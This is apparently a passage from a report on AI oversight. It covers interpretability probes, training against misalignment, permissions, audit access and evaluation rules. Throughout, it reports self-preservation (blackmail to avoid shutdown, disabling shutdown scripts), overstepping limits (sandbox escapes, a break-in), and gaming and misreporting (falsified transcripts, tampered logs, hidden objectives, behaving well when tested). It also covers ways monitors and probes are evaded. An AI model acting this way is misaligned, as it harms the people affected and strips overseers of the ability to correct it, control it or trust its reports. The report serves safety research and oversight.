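Steering is only one way to act on what a probe finds. The developer of a triage assistant could instead send every message to which the probe gives a high hazard score to a nurse, retrain the model, rebuild it around named medical concepts, or require a clinician's approval before any advice goes out. Only the first option depends on the probe, and even then the probe only flags messages for the nurse, who prevents the injury.

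A small formula shows where each safeguard acts. Suppose an AI agent attempts something harmful in a share $a$ of its tasks, a monitor fails to stop a share $m$ of those attempts, and the agent's permissions let a share $b$ of the remaining attempts succeed. The share of tasks that end in harm is

$$h = a \times m \times b$$

Training mostly aims to lower $a$, a probe with a response attached lowers $m$, and tighter permissions lower $b$. If there are 1,000 attempts in a million tasks, a monitor that stops 90 per cent of the attempts leaves 100, and permissions that block 80 per cent of those leave 20. Developers usually test each safeguard separately, but multiplying the results is only correct if the safeguards fail independently. A polite message that misleads a customer may look harmless to the monitor and need no special permission. If all the attempts the monitor misses are like this,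 100 succeed instead of 20.

| Change | What it alters | How to show success | How it can fail | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a response | What people or software do after a high score | Fewer harmful acts completed, at a tolerable rate of false alarms | Missed cases, false alarms, late responses | Labelled data, access to activations, time spent on alerts |
| Training | The weights, and so the model's tendencies | Better conduct in situations unlike the training data | Improvement only on cases like the tests | Training data, computing, repeated evaluation |
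| Architecture | The routes information can take through the model | Editing a named part changes the output as expected | Information takes an unnamed route | Often a newly trained model, sometimes a less capable one |
| Surroundings | Instructions, filters and what the model can reach | Forbidden actions fail when testers attempt them | Gaps in the restrictions, or harm through permitted actions | Delay and lost usefulness |

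### Training on actions and training on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how far training carries over. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. The researchers measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option in three such tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), then fine-tuned it on different kinds of data.

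| Added training data | Tokens | Harmful choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines the harmful option | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, model declines and discusses its values | about 29 million | about 3 |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1 |

The second and third rows of data show the same action, so the large difference between them must come from the rest of the reply. The researchers generated the better replies with an added instruction, for instance to be open about uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, then deleted the instruction before training. The "reasons" here are explanations written for the user, because the model's separate reasoning mode was switched off.

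In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks, whereas in the tests the model itself has the dilemma and can act with software tools. Training on the advice data still worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the tests, and it gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests, but not on audits that the training had not targeted. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it can stop a model from failing the tests while leaving most of the problem in place.

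It is less clear that the reasons themselves caused the effect. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent. The rewriting presumably improved the reasons, but it may also have improved the advice.

The researchers also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, without any examples of the model giving good answers. Most of this material had nothing to do with blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In separate runs on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning. Kutasov's group doesn't claim that any of this would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

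A low score on such tests can also mean that the model has recognised the test. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests, and its measured rate of misalignment dropped to zero. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers then subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, and the model misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Subtracting the vector might itself have caused the misbehaviour, if the vector also contained something related to misalignment, but Google DeepMind's team doubts this. If the team is right, Anthropic's researchers used an internal direction to find a failure of training that the behavioural tests had missed, rather than to raise alerts or correct answers.

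Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, judges that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report evidence that training can generalise. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits over several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Each training run took about 30 minutes on one processor, and the best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

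These findings are compatible. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress. Developers can apparently often train away a failure they can measure, and the fix can hold in somewhat different settings, but this helps little with failures nobody has identified.

### Training with internal directions

Some training methods use the same kind of direction that a probe reads. One such direction is the persona vector, the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a character trait and when it does not. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract this vector from only a written description of the trait. Developers can steer against the vector to suppress the trait, or monitor activations along it to check, for example, whether fine-tuning has made a model more sycophantic.

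The vector can also be useful during fine-tuning. Suppose a flawed dataset would push the model's average activation 3 units along the vector for sycophancy. If a developer adds those 3 units artificially during training, the weights need to change less to fit the data. The developer stops adding the vector when training ends, and ideally the model is no more sycophantic than before. A developer who instead trained the model normally would have to subtract 3 units during every reply, with the side effects on relevance and coherence that Bas and Novak measured.

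Concept-ablation fine-tuning is meant for training data in which an unwanted cue always accompanies the right answer. Google DeepMind gives the example of a capable model that notices hints that it is in training. Developers don't want good behaviour to depend on these hints, but they may be unable to remove them all from the data. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, supervised by the team, removed the directions for unwanted concepts from the model's activations during fine-tuning, without changing the data.

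Two invented numbers show why this can work. Let the first number in each activation be the cue and the second the property that the model should learn. In training, the activation is (2, 1) whenever the right answer is "yes" and (−2, −1) whenever it is "no". A linear classifier that starts with zero weights will end up with weights in the ratio 2 to 1, because the cue is twice as strong. If the cue and the property later disagree, as in (−2, 1), its score is proportional to

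$$2 \times (-2) + 1 \times 1 = -3$$

and the classifier follows the cue. If the developer sets the first number to zero throughout training, its weight stays at zero. The score for (−2, 1) is then positive, and the classifier follows the property even after the cue returns.

Casademunt and Juang first tried removing the unwanted directions from the gradients, the quantities that determine how training changes the weights. That failed, possibly because the cue remained in the activations, where later layers could learn to use it. Removing the cue from the activations helped prevent emergent misalignment. The method still depends on finding the right directions, and the amnesic probing experiments showed that a network can hold the same information in a form that linear ablation does not remove.

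Neither method rewards the model for a low probe score, which matters because a probe used as a training target can stop measuring what it measured before.

### Routing decisions through named concepts

A probe is an addition to a finished network, and nothing obliges the network to use what it reads. Concept bottleneck models build in that obligation. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, list them among the methods that let experts control a model directly. One part of the model, $g$, estimates a set of concepts that people have chosen in advance, and a second part, $f$, makes the decision from those estimates alone:

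$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

In a triage model, the concepts might be "takes a blood thinner", "has taken ibuprofen" and "reports bleeding". If the model overlooks the ibuprofen, a clinician can correct that one estimate, and $f$ will recalculate the advice. The developer needs labels for every concept as well as for the final decision, and one common approach is to train both parts together on a combined loss:

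$$L = L_{\text{decision}}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_{j} L_{\text{concept}}(\hat c_j, c_j)$$

A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on getting the concepts right.

If the estimates were strictly yes or no, three concepts could describe only $2^3 = 8$ kinds of patient, and $f$ would have to give the same output for every patient of the same kind. This limit makes the design easy to inspect, but it reduces accuracy whenever the chosen concepts leave out something relevant.

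In practice the estimates are usually decimals, which can carry extra information. The first part could learn to give "has taken ibuprofen" a score of 0.91 for patients over 70 and 0.92 for younger ones. The decision could then depend on age even though age is not one of the concepts, and a clinician reading the scores would have no reason to suspect it. A clinician who corrected the score to 1 would also erase the information about age, so a true correction could make the advice worse. Rounding the scores prevents this but loses the accuracy that the hidden information provided.

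A designer creates a wider bypass by adding an unlabelled channel $r$ alongside the concepts, so that $\hat y = f(\hat c, r)$. A language model's designer might do this because no list of concepts covers everything needed to write fluent text. But if $r$ contains the same information as the concepts, $f$ can ignore them. This could explain why, in the triage study, switching off Steerling-8B's hazard concepts had about as much effect as switching off random ones, although the study did not trace the cause.

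Two tests can expose a bypass. One is to change a concept and check whether the output changes as it should. The other is to train one predictor of the final decision on the model's concept scores and another on experts' yes-or-no labels for the same concepts. If the scores predict the decision clearly better than careful labels do, they probably contain information beyond the concepts.

Architecture can also determine what knowledge a model contains. Anthropic describes a way to confine dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and dangerous uses, to particular modules of a language model during pretraining. The developer can then switch those modules on or off for different users. A probe has to recognise each dangerous request as it arrives, but a model without the knowledge should be unable to answer any of them, provided that the separation is complete and the model can't work out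 the answers from its remaining knowledge.

Most inherently interpretable models have so far been too expensive to build at the scale of the largest models. Google DeepMind sees some progress on them but no sign that they will become cheap enough for frontier systems. A developer can fit a probe to an existing model in an afternoon, whereas changing the architecture usually requires training a new model from scratch.

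### Preventing an act without reading the model

The easiest remedy may be a clearer instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind studied Gemini 2.5 Pro as it worked through maths problems in a terminal, with a warning that it would shut down before finishing them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. After reading its written reasoning, the researchers concluded that the model was confused by conflicting instructions, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added that the shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

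No probe was necessary, and a probe for self-preservation might even have misled researchers. However, the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer instruction.

Output filters and permissions don't rely on the model to behave well. A filter that blocks any reply containing a patient's identity number works equally well whether the model included the number deliberately or by mistake. It can't catch harm that leaves no recognisable mark in the text, such as a missing warning. Permissions provide a stronger safeguard, since an agent with read-only access to medical records cannot delete one through that account, whatever its activations represent. They are also the easiest of all the safeguards to verify, because testers can attempt the deletion themselves without waiting for the model to misbehave or interpreting its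 internal state.

Restrictions can still have gaps, and capable models find some of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around limits on its access and tools, with minimal real-world impact in the cases found so far. Restrictions that hold also block some useful work. For example, an agent barred from deleting records can't remove a duplicate.

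The harder limit is that a model can cause some harm through actions it must be allowed to take. A triage assistant, for example, has to be able to advise patients, and its advice may be bad. Permissions strict enough to rule out bad advice would rule out good advice too. In the formula, $b$ cannot fall any further, so the developer has to lower $a$ through training or $m$ through monitoring. Probes are most useful in such cases, especially if the harmful output also looks normal to a reader. Where a simple permission would block the act, even an excellent probe is only a backup.

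### Usefulness and understanding

If a clearer prompt works as well as an interpretability method, people may ask what interpretability is for. Orgad and colleagues argue that the field should judge its work by actionability. Work is actionable, in their sense, if its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. They grade work on how precisely it specifies the action and how well it has shown that the action helps. Tests of whether an action helps should include comparisons with ordinary methods such as prompting and fine-tuning, because interpretability researchers who compare their methods only with one another are "grading on a curve".

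By this standard, the hazard probe's AUROC of 98 per cent counts for little by itself. It would count for more if a clinic that sent high-scoring messages to a nurse missed fewer hazards than it would with a better prompt and the same number of nurses.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reached a similar position after being disappointed with its own work. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and tracked how accurately they rebuilt activations. The accuracy improved, but Google DeepMind says the team learned far more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, the researchers had predicted that probes built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They now advise starting with the simplest method that might work and spending about two weeks on open-ended exploration before looking for a task that could test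 its findings. Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey writes that it used to aim mainly at a full account of a model's mechanisms and now gives more weight to work that could affect safety within 18 months.

The case against this shift is that nobody can tell in advance which discoveries will matter. David Bau, whom Orgad and colleagues cite, defends curiosity-driven research on these grounds. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asked readers to imagine if Newton or Darwin had needed to predict the practical benefits of mechanics or evolution before working out the theory. Another commenter replied that most progress comes from modest steps, and a third that curiosity also produced today's risky AI systems.

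*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, argues that methods that read a model's internals take extra work, and that researchers compare them with black-box methods that avoid this work. Researchers then keep whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The post argues that they should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

The worry behind that choice is sound, though the choice is too stark, because building a useful tool is different from finding a true explanation. The steering vector for evaluation awareness worked even though nobody fully understood what it changed. The research on Othello-GPT established a good deal about how a network represents a board, but hardly anyone needs to control a program that plays legal Othello moves. If researchers judged work only by its practical benefit, they would undervalue the Othello-GPT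 result and might accept a wrong explanation because the tool associated with it worked.

The pragmatists mostly avoid this mistake. Google DeepMind counts a correct prediction about an experiment as a test of understanding, and Orgad and colleagues want evidence that changing the components named in an explanation has the predicted effect. The linear probes in Othello-GPT would pass both tests. Researchers still disagree about how long to pursue an idea that has not yet produced a testable prediction. Two weeks is probably too short for some good ideas, but the year of work on autoencoders is a fair argument for some limit.

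## What outside overseers can conclude from probe results

A developer can find out whether a probe is useful by trying it on its own models and traffic, but people outside the company usually see only the result. For example, a developer might tell an evaluator that its deception probe raised no alerts in 10,000 test conversations, and conclude that a new model is safe to deploy. A regulator might receive the same claim in a safety report, and an incident investigator might receive it after something has gone wrong.

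### From a quiet probe to a safe model

The argument needs six premises, and each requires its own evidence.

1. The developer tested the model that it will deploy. The overseer needs to know which version of the weights the probe read, and needs new test results if the developer has fine-tuned the model since.
2. The probe would have raised an alert if the model had deceived anyone. This requires catch rates at the threshold the developer actually used, measured on verified lies of every kind that matters.
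3. Nobody has optimised the model to keep the probe quiet. Training records can show whether probe scores affected the rewards or the choice of data. They should also show how the developer picked the final version, since choosing the lowest-scoring of twenty candidates is a mild form of the same thing.
4. The tests gave the model a reason and an opportunity to deceive. Good evidence would be another model, known to be deceptive, that does deceive people in the same tests.
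5. The model will behave in use as it did in the tests. To support this, the developer can test whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, compare the test prompts with real traffic, and keep monitoring after release.
6. A model that doesn't deceive anyone is safe. No deception probe can support this premise, because an honest model can still give a patient bad advice or help an attacker.

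A quiet probe can be entirely correct and still be weak evidence. Suppose an evaluator starts with a probability $p$ that the model is disposed to deceive people in use. Let $q$ be the chance that such a model deceives anyone during the tests, and $r$ the chance that the probe catches it if it does. Ignoring false alarms, the probability after a quiet result is

$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{quiet}) = \frac{p\,(1 - qr)}{1 - pqr}$$

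The table starts from a probability of 10 per cent.

| Chance of deception during the tests | Catch rate | Probability after a quiet result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 9.1% |

If a deceptive model would usually behave well in the tests, nearly doubling the share of deception the probe detects hardly changes what overseers can conclude. They learn more from a mediocre probe used in realistic tests than from an excellent one used in tests the model can recognise.

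### What different kinds of access allow

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper and colleagues, is an early argument for deeper access. It distinguishes black-box access, partial access to internals, and white-box access, and adds what it calls outside-the-box access, which includes documentation and training data. The table applies these distinctions to a probe result.

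| Access | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's written report | Whether the arithmetic is right and the controls fit the claim | Whether the developer left out bad results |
| Inputs and outputs | Whether the model lies on new prompts | Every probe score |
| Output probabilities and full written reasoning | Whether a simpler lie test agrees with the probe, and whether the model mentions being tested | Anything the model computes without writing it down |
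| Activations, with the ability to steer | Whether the probe survives negations, matched pairs and new kinds of lie, and whether its direction affects behaviour | How the developer trained the model and chose the probe |
| Fine-tuning | Whether the probe catches a secret that the outsider has trained into the same model | The developer's own training process |
| Training data and records | Whether probe scores influenced training, and where a flaw came from | Whether the records are complete |

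On the eight model organisms in *Telling FIBS*, comparing the output probabilities of admitting and denying a lie worked about as well as a large probe. An evaluator who can see output probabilities but not activations could therefore still run a meaningful check on a developer's claim.

Some valuable experiments need only the ability to edit the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes one on OpenAI's o3 model. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when the researchers removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted it.

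*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) compares evaluating a model only through its outputs to doing biology without a microscope. This is a fair argument for giving evaluators access to a model's internals, but biologists can check a microscope on a slide with known contents, while deception researchers have very few models whose lies they have verified. An evaluator with full access to activations could therefore still struggle to establish what share of lies a probe detects.

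Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to get, at a minimum, the model's full written reasoning, fine-tuning access, versions with fewer safety measures, the relevant tools and the activations. It also proposes that if a developer's own evaluators relied on some kind of access, outside evaluators should get the equivalent unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from these rules, but equivalent access is sensible in any case because outside evaluators can't check a steering experiment without being able to steer the model.

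One of its supporting arguments, that training suppresses signals in activations less easily than it suppresses outputs, is weaker. That may be true of ordinary safety training, but it doesn't make a probe safe from deliberate evasion. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) cites work in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's catch rate to zero, though they needed access to the probe or control over training.

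### What the rules provide

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. A code of practice describes one way to meet them, but providers can show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a standard for evaluations that covers several of the six premises. An evaluation must have internal validity, meaning that its results are as accurate as possible in the test setting. Developers can show this by, for example, controlling for confounding variables, keeping test data out of training, and measuring the model's ability to evade oversight. It must also have external validity, meaning that its results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Others must be able to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions, which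 outsiders cannot do for a probe result without access to the model's activations.

Companies that sign the code must also have independent outsiders evaluate their models. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists two exceptions: the model is already proven comparably safe to another, or the company can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Its summary says the evaluators should get adequate access, for example to activations, output scores, written reasoning and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures.

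Apollo Research says the same list comes from the provisions for in-house evaluators, where the words "as appropriate" qualify it, and asks for official guidelines on what outside evaluators should receive. Outside evaluators who are refused activations therefore can't rely on the code to settle whether they should get them. The European Commission is in a stronger position because its enforcement powers, due to start on 2 August 2026, include access to models.

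Elsewhere, outside evaluators mostly depend on the access companies choose to give. Apollo Research calls this a "voluntary access paradigm" and notes that even a model's written reasoning is only sometimes available. It suggests that governments could also require deeper access when they buy AI systems for high-stakes uses.

### The hidden-objective game

Anthropic has tested how much internal access helps an audit when the right answer is already known. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers trained to please reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 and trained it to exploit 47, and it exploited the other five as well. They also trained it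 never to admit why it exploited them.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data. The others made their breakthroughs by finding the documents about reward-model errors. Because only one team lacked the data, the comparison can't show how much access mattered, but the other teams' accounts suggest that it mattered a great deal.

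The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features of a sparse autoencoder until it found one connected to reward-model errors. An ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to that sentence found the same documents equally well, so the result is weaker evidence than it first seemed that the team had extracted a secret from the model.

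The autoencoder did better when the starting point was only a symptom. A search using a chocolate omelette recipe turned up more recipes. But while the model was writing such a recipe, features about reward-model errors were active alongside those about cooking. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate.

A probe would have been a poor tool for this audit because someone has to choose its labels first. Nobody who had only noticed odd recipes would have trained a probe for "exploits errors in reward models". An autoencoder or a search can suggest a hypothesis, and a probe or a steering experiment can then test it. Anthropic concludes that the exercise doesn't establish whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. Real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

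### Suppressing test awareness

The steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, mentioned in the previous section, bears directly on whether a model will behave in use as it did in tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested the model before release, couldn't rule out that the model's deception rates were low partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how its researchers investigated this. They chose 14 vectors that might represent test awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations for two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers then steered the model away from each vector in situations designed to tempt it,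 such as a chance to delete incriminating files. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Misaligned actions, older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | over 80 | 0 | 0 to 9 | about 11 |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100 | 0 | up to a few | over 40 |
| Financial crimes | 10 | 0 | 0 | not stated |

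In the tempting scenarios, steering against any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often, but it led to misaligned actions for only some of them. Steering against ten random autoencoder features led to no misaligned actions, so it is unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. This control is weaker for the four vectors derived from pairs of prompts, because the random features were matched in length only to the vectors that came from the autoencoder.

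The vectors might contain something besides test awareness, and steering might have damaged the model's reasoning. In one steered run, the model deleted the files without any of the deliberation it normally writes before misbehaving. Even if the vectors represent test awareness, the model may not have been scheming. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply remind the model of its principles. Even with steering, the model behaved at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4.

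Reading the features was much less informative than steering with them. The researchers sampled 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among those that didn't mention a test, the features' strength only weakly predicted misaligned actions. An overseer who saw these readings but not the steering results would have had little reason to doubt the model's perfect score.

According to Apollo Research, Anthropic later ran similar experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Apollo Research advises evaluators to assume that test awareness is always present and always distorts black-box results. That assumption is prudent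 when planning an audit, but the financial-crimes result shows that it isn't always true.

### Descriptions that sound like testimony

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic's probes and a tool that describes activations in words found signs of unmentioned test awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, while the model expressed such awareness at a rate of 0.8 per cent. Apollo Research cites a further result from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the paired models that Anthropic also used to audit Claude Opus 4.6. The NLAs' descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16 per cent of the time when the model had never mentioned it.

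These figures are hard to interpret without a way to confirm individual cases. Devbunova's probe for test awareness, for example, turned out to respond to the layout of benchmark questions. An NLA has a further problem because its fluent sentences can sound like the model's own account of its thinking.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) tested whether such sentences help a monitor separate true claims from false ones. Training rewards an NLA for descriptions from which its second model can rebuild the activation, but this doesn't guarantee that the words have their usual meaning. Suppose the describing model always wrote "Tuesday" for Thursday and "Thursday" for Tuesday, and the rebuilding model swapped them back. The rebuilt activations would be just as good, but a human reader would get both days wrong every time. Denamganaï proves more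 generally that no reconstruction score can guarantee what a reader will learn from the descriptions.

The experiments used 96 real conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. A monitor then ranked the accounts. Its gain, like Garg's share of headroom, is zero if the evidence helps no more than evidence shuffled between conversations, and 100 per cent if the ranking is perfect. A language-model monitor gained 12 per cent for Qwen and about 25 per cent for Gemma when it read the NLA's descriptions, and 92 to 100 per cent when it read the transcript. The descriptions were good enough to identify which conversation an activation came from, but they lost most of the details that separated a true account from a false one.

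An overseer with the transcript doesn't need an NLA for such details, so it is more important to test NLAs on something the transcript doesn't settle. Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, much as Oldfield and colleagues did. A linear probe could find this information in the activations. The NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of the information. Activation oracles also recovered less than the probe.

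Both models were fairly small and open, and an NLA for a Claude model may do better. Still, an auditor should treat a description as a lead to follow up with a probe, a changed prompt or a steering experiment. If a developer quotes a description as evidence that its model had no bad intentions, the auditor should give it very little weight.

### Why transcripts are no longer enough

Overseers have so far relied mostly on what models do and write. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports, based on AISI's tests of unreleased models, that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

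Newer models can solve harder problems without writing down any reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, and at escaping weak simulated sandboxes without alerting a monitor that sees only their actions. The tests of reasoning used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide anything in ordinary use.

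An earlier OpenAI paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, was more reassuring. It found that most leading models were fairly easy to monitor, with no material decline from reinforcement learning. But it also found that models are generally easier to monitor when they write out longer reasoning, so they may become harder to monitor if they need to write less of it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. For probes, this is consistent with AISI's own study of lie detectors, in which the detectors did much worse on trained deception than on prompted lies. The researchers in that study relied on written reasoning to verify the lies. If models stop writing such reasoning, overseers will need probes more, but researchers will find it harder to test them.

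### Evidence after an incident

In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to trick the benchmark's scorer, including through attempts to tamper with logs. OpenAI had decided which dates counted as part of the incident.

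The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. According to Henry, their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used to coordinate. Agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The falsifications METR found were small, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed better ones. The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, an internal research prototype, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

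Henry found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's report, and says the same of OpenAI's. OpenAI may have examined activations without publishing anything about it, but no outsider could check. OpenAI's current system for monitoring written reasoning was a more obvious omission than probes. It wasn't running at the time, but OpenAI says it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in.

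The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, including the agents' "motives". Internal evidence could help companies investigate those motives if they prepare for it. They can recompute activations later from the model's weights and the exact text, so they don't need to store every activation. But they need a record of the text that the agents can't edit, because a falsified transcript would produce the wrong activations.

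### What a probe report should disclose

Publishing a probe's weights would help people evade it, so some details belong in a confidential report to the overseer. That report should include at least the following:

- The version of the model that the probe read, and every change since. Fine-tuning made some of Duan's probes unusable.
- How the developer defined the labels and who checked them. Many of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed on review.
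- Every probe, layer and token position that the developer tried, and the data used to choose between them. Natarajan and colleagues' highest average came from choosing probes on the test data.
- Results on data that separate the property from likely confounds, such as the obedience that misled several probes in von Klinski and colleagues' tests.
- Results on cases where the text doesn't give the answer away, which reduced one set of sandbagging probes almost to guessing.
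- The catch rate and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, for each kind of harm and length of conversation. A good AUROC hid the failure of Gao's probe, and tests on short prompts alone would have hidden how badly the averaging probe did on long ones.
- The users and situations that the tests covered. The Bird Labs organism would have looked innocent to an auditor who posed only as a free user.
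- Whether the model recognised the tests, and what happened when researchers suppressed that recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.
- Any use of probe scores in training or in choosing which version to release, since control over training was one way to silence the probe in Bailey and colleagues' work.
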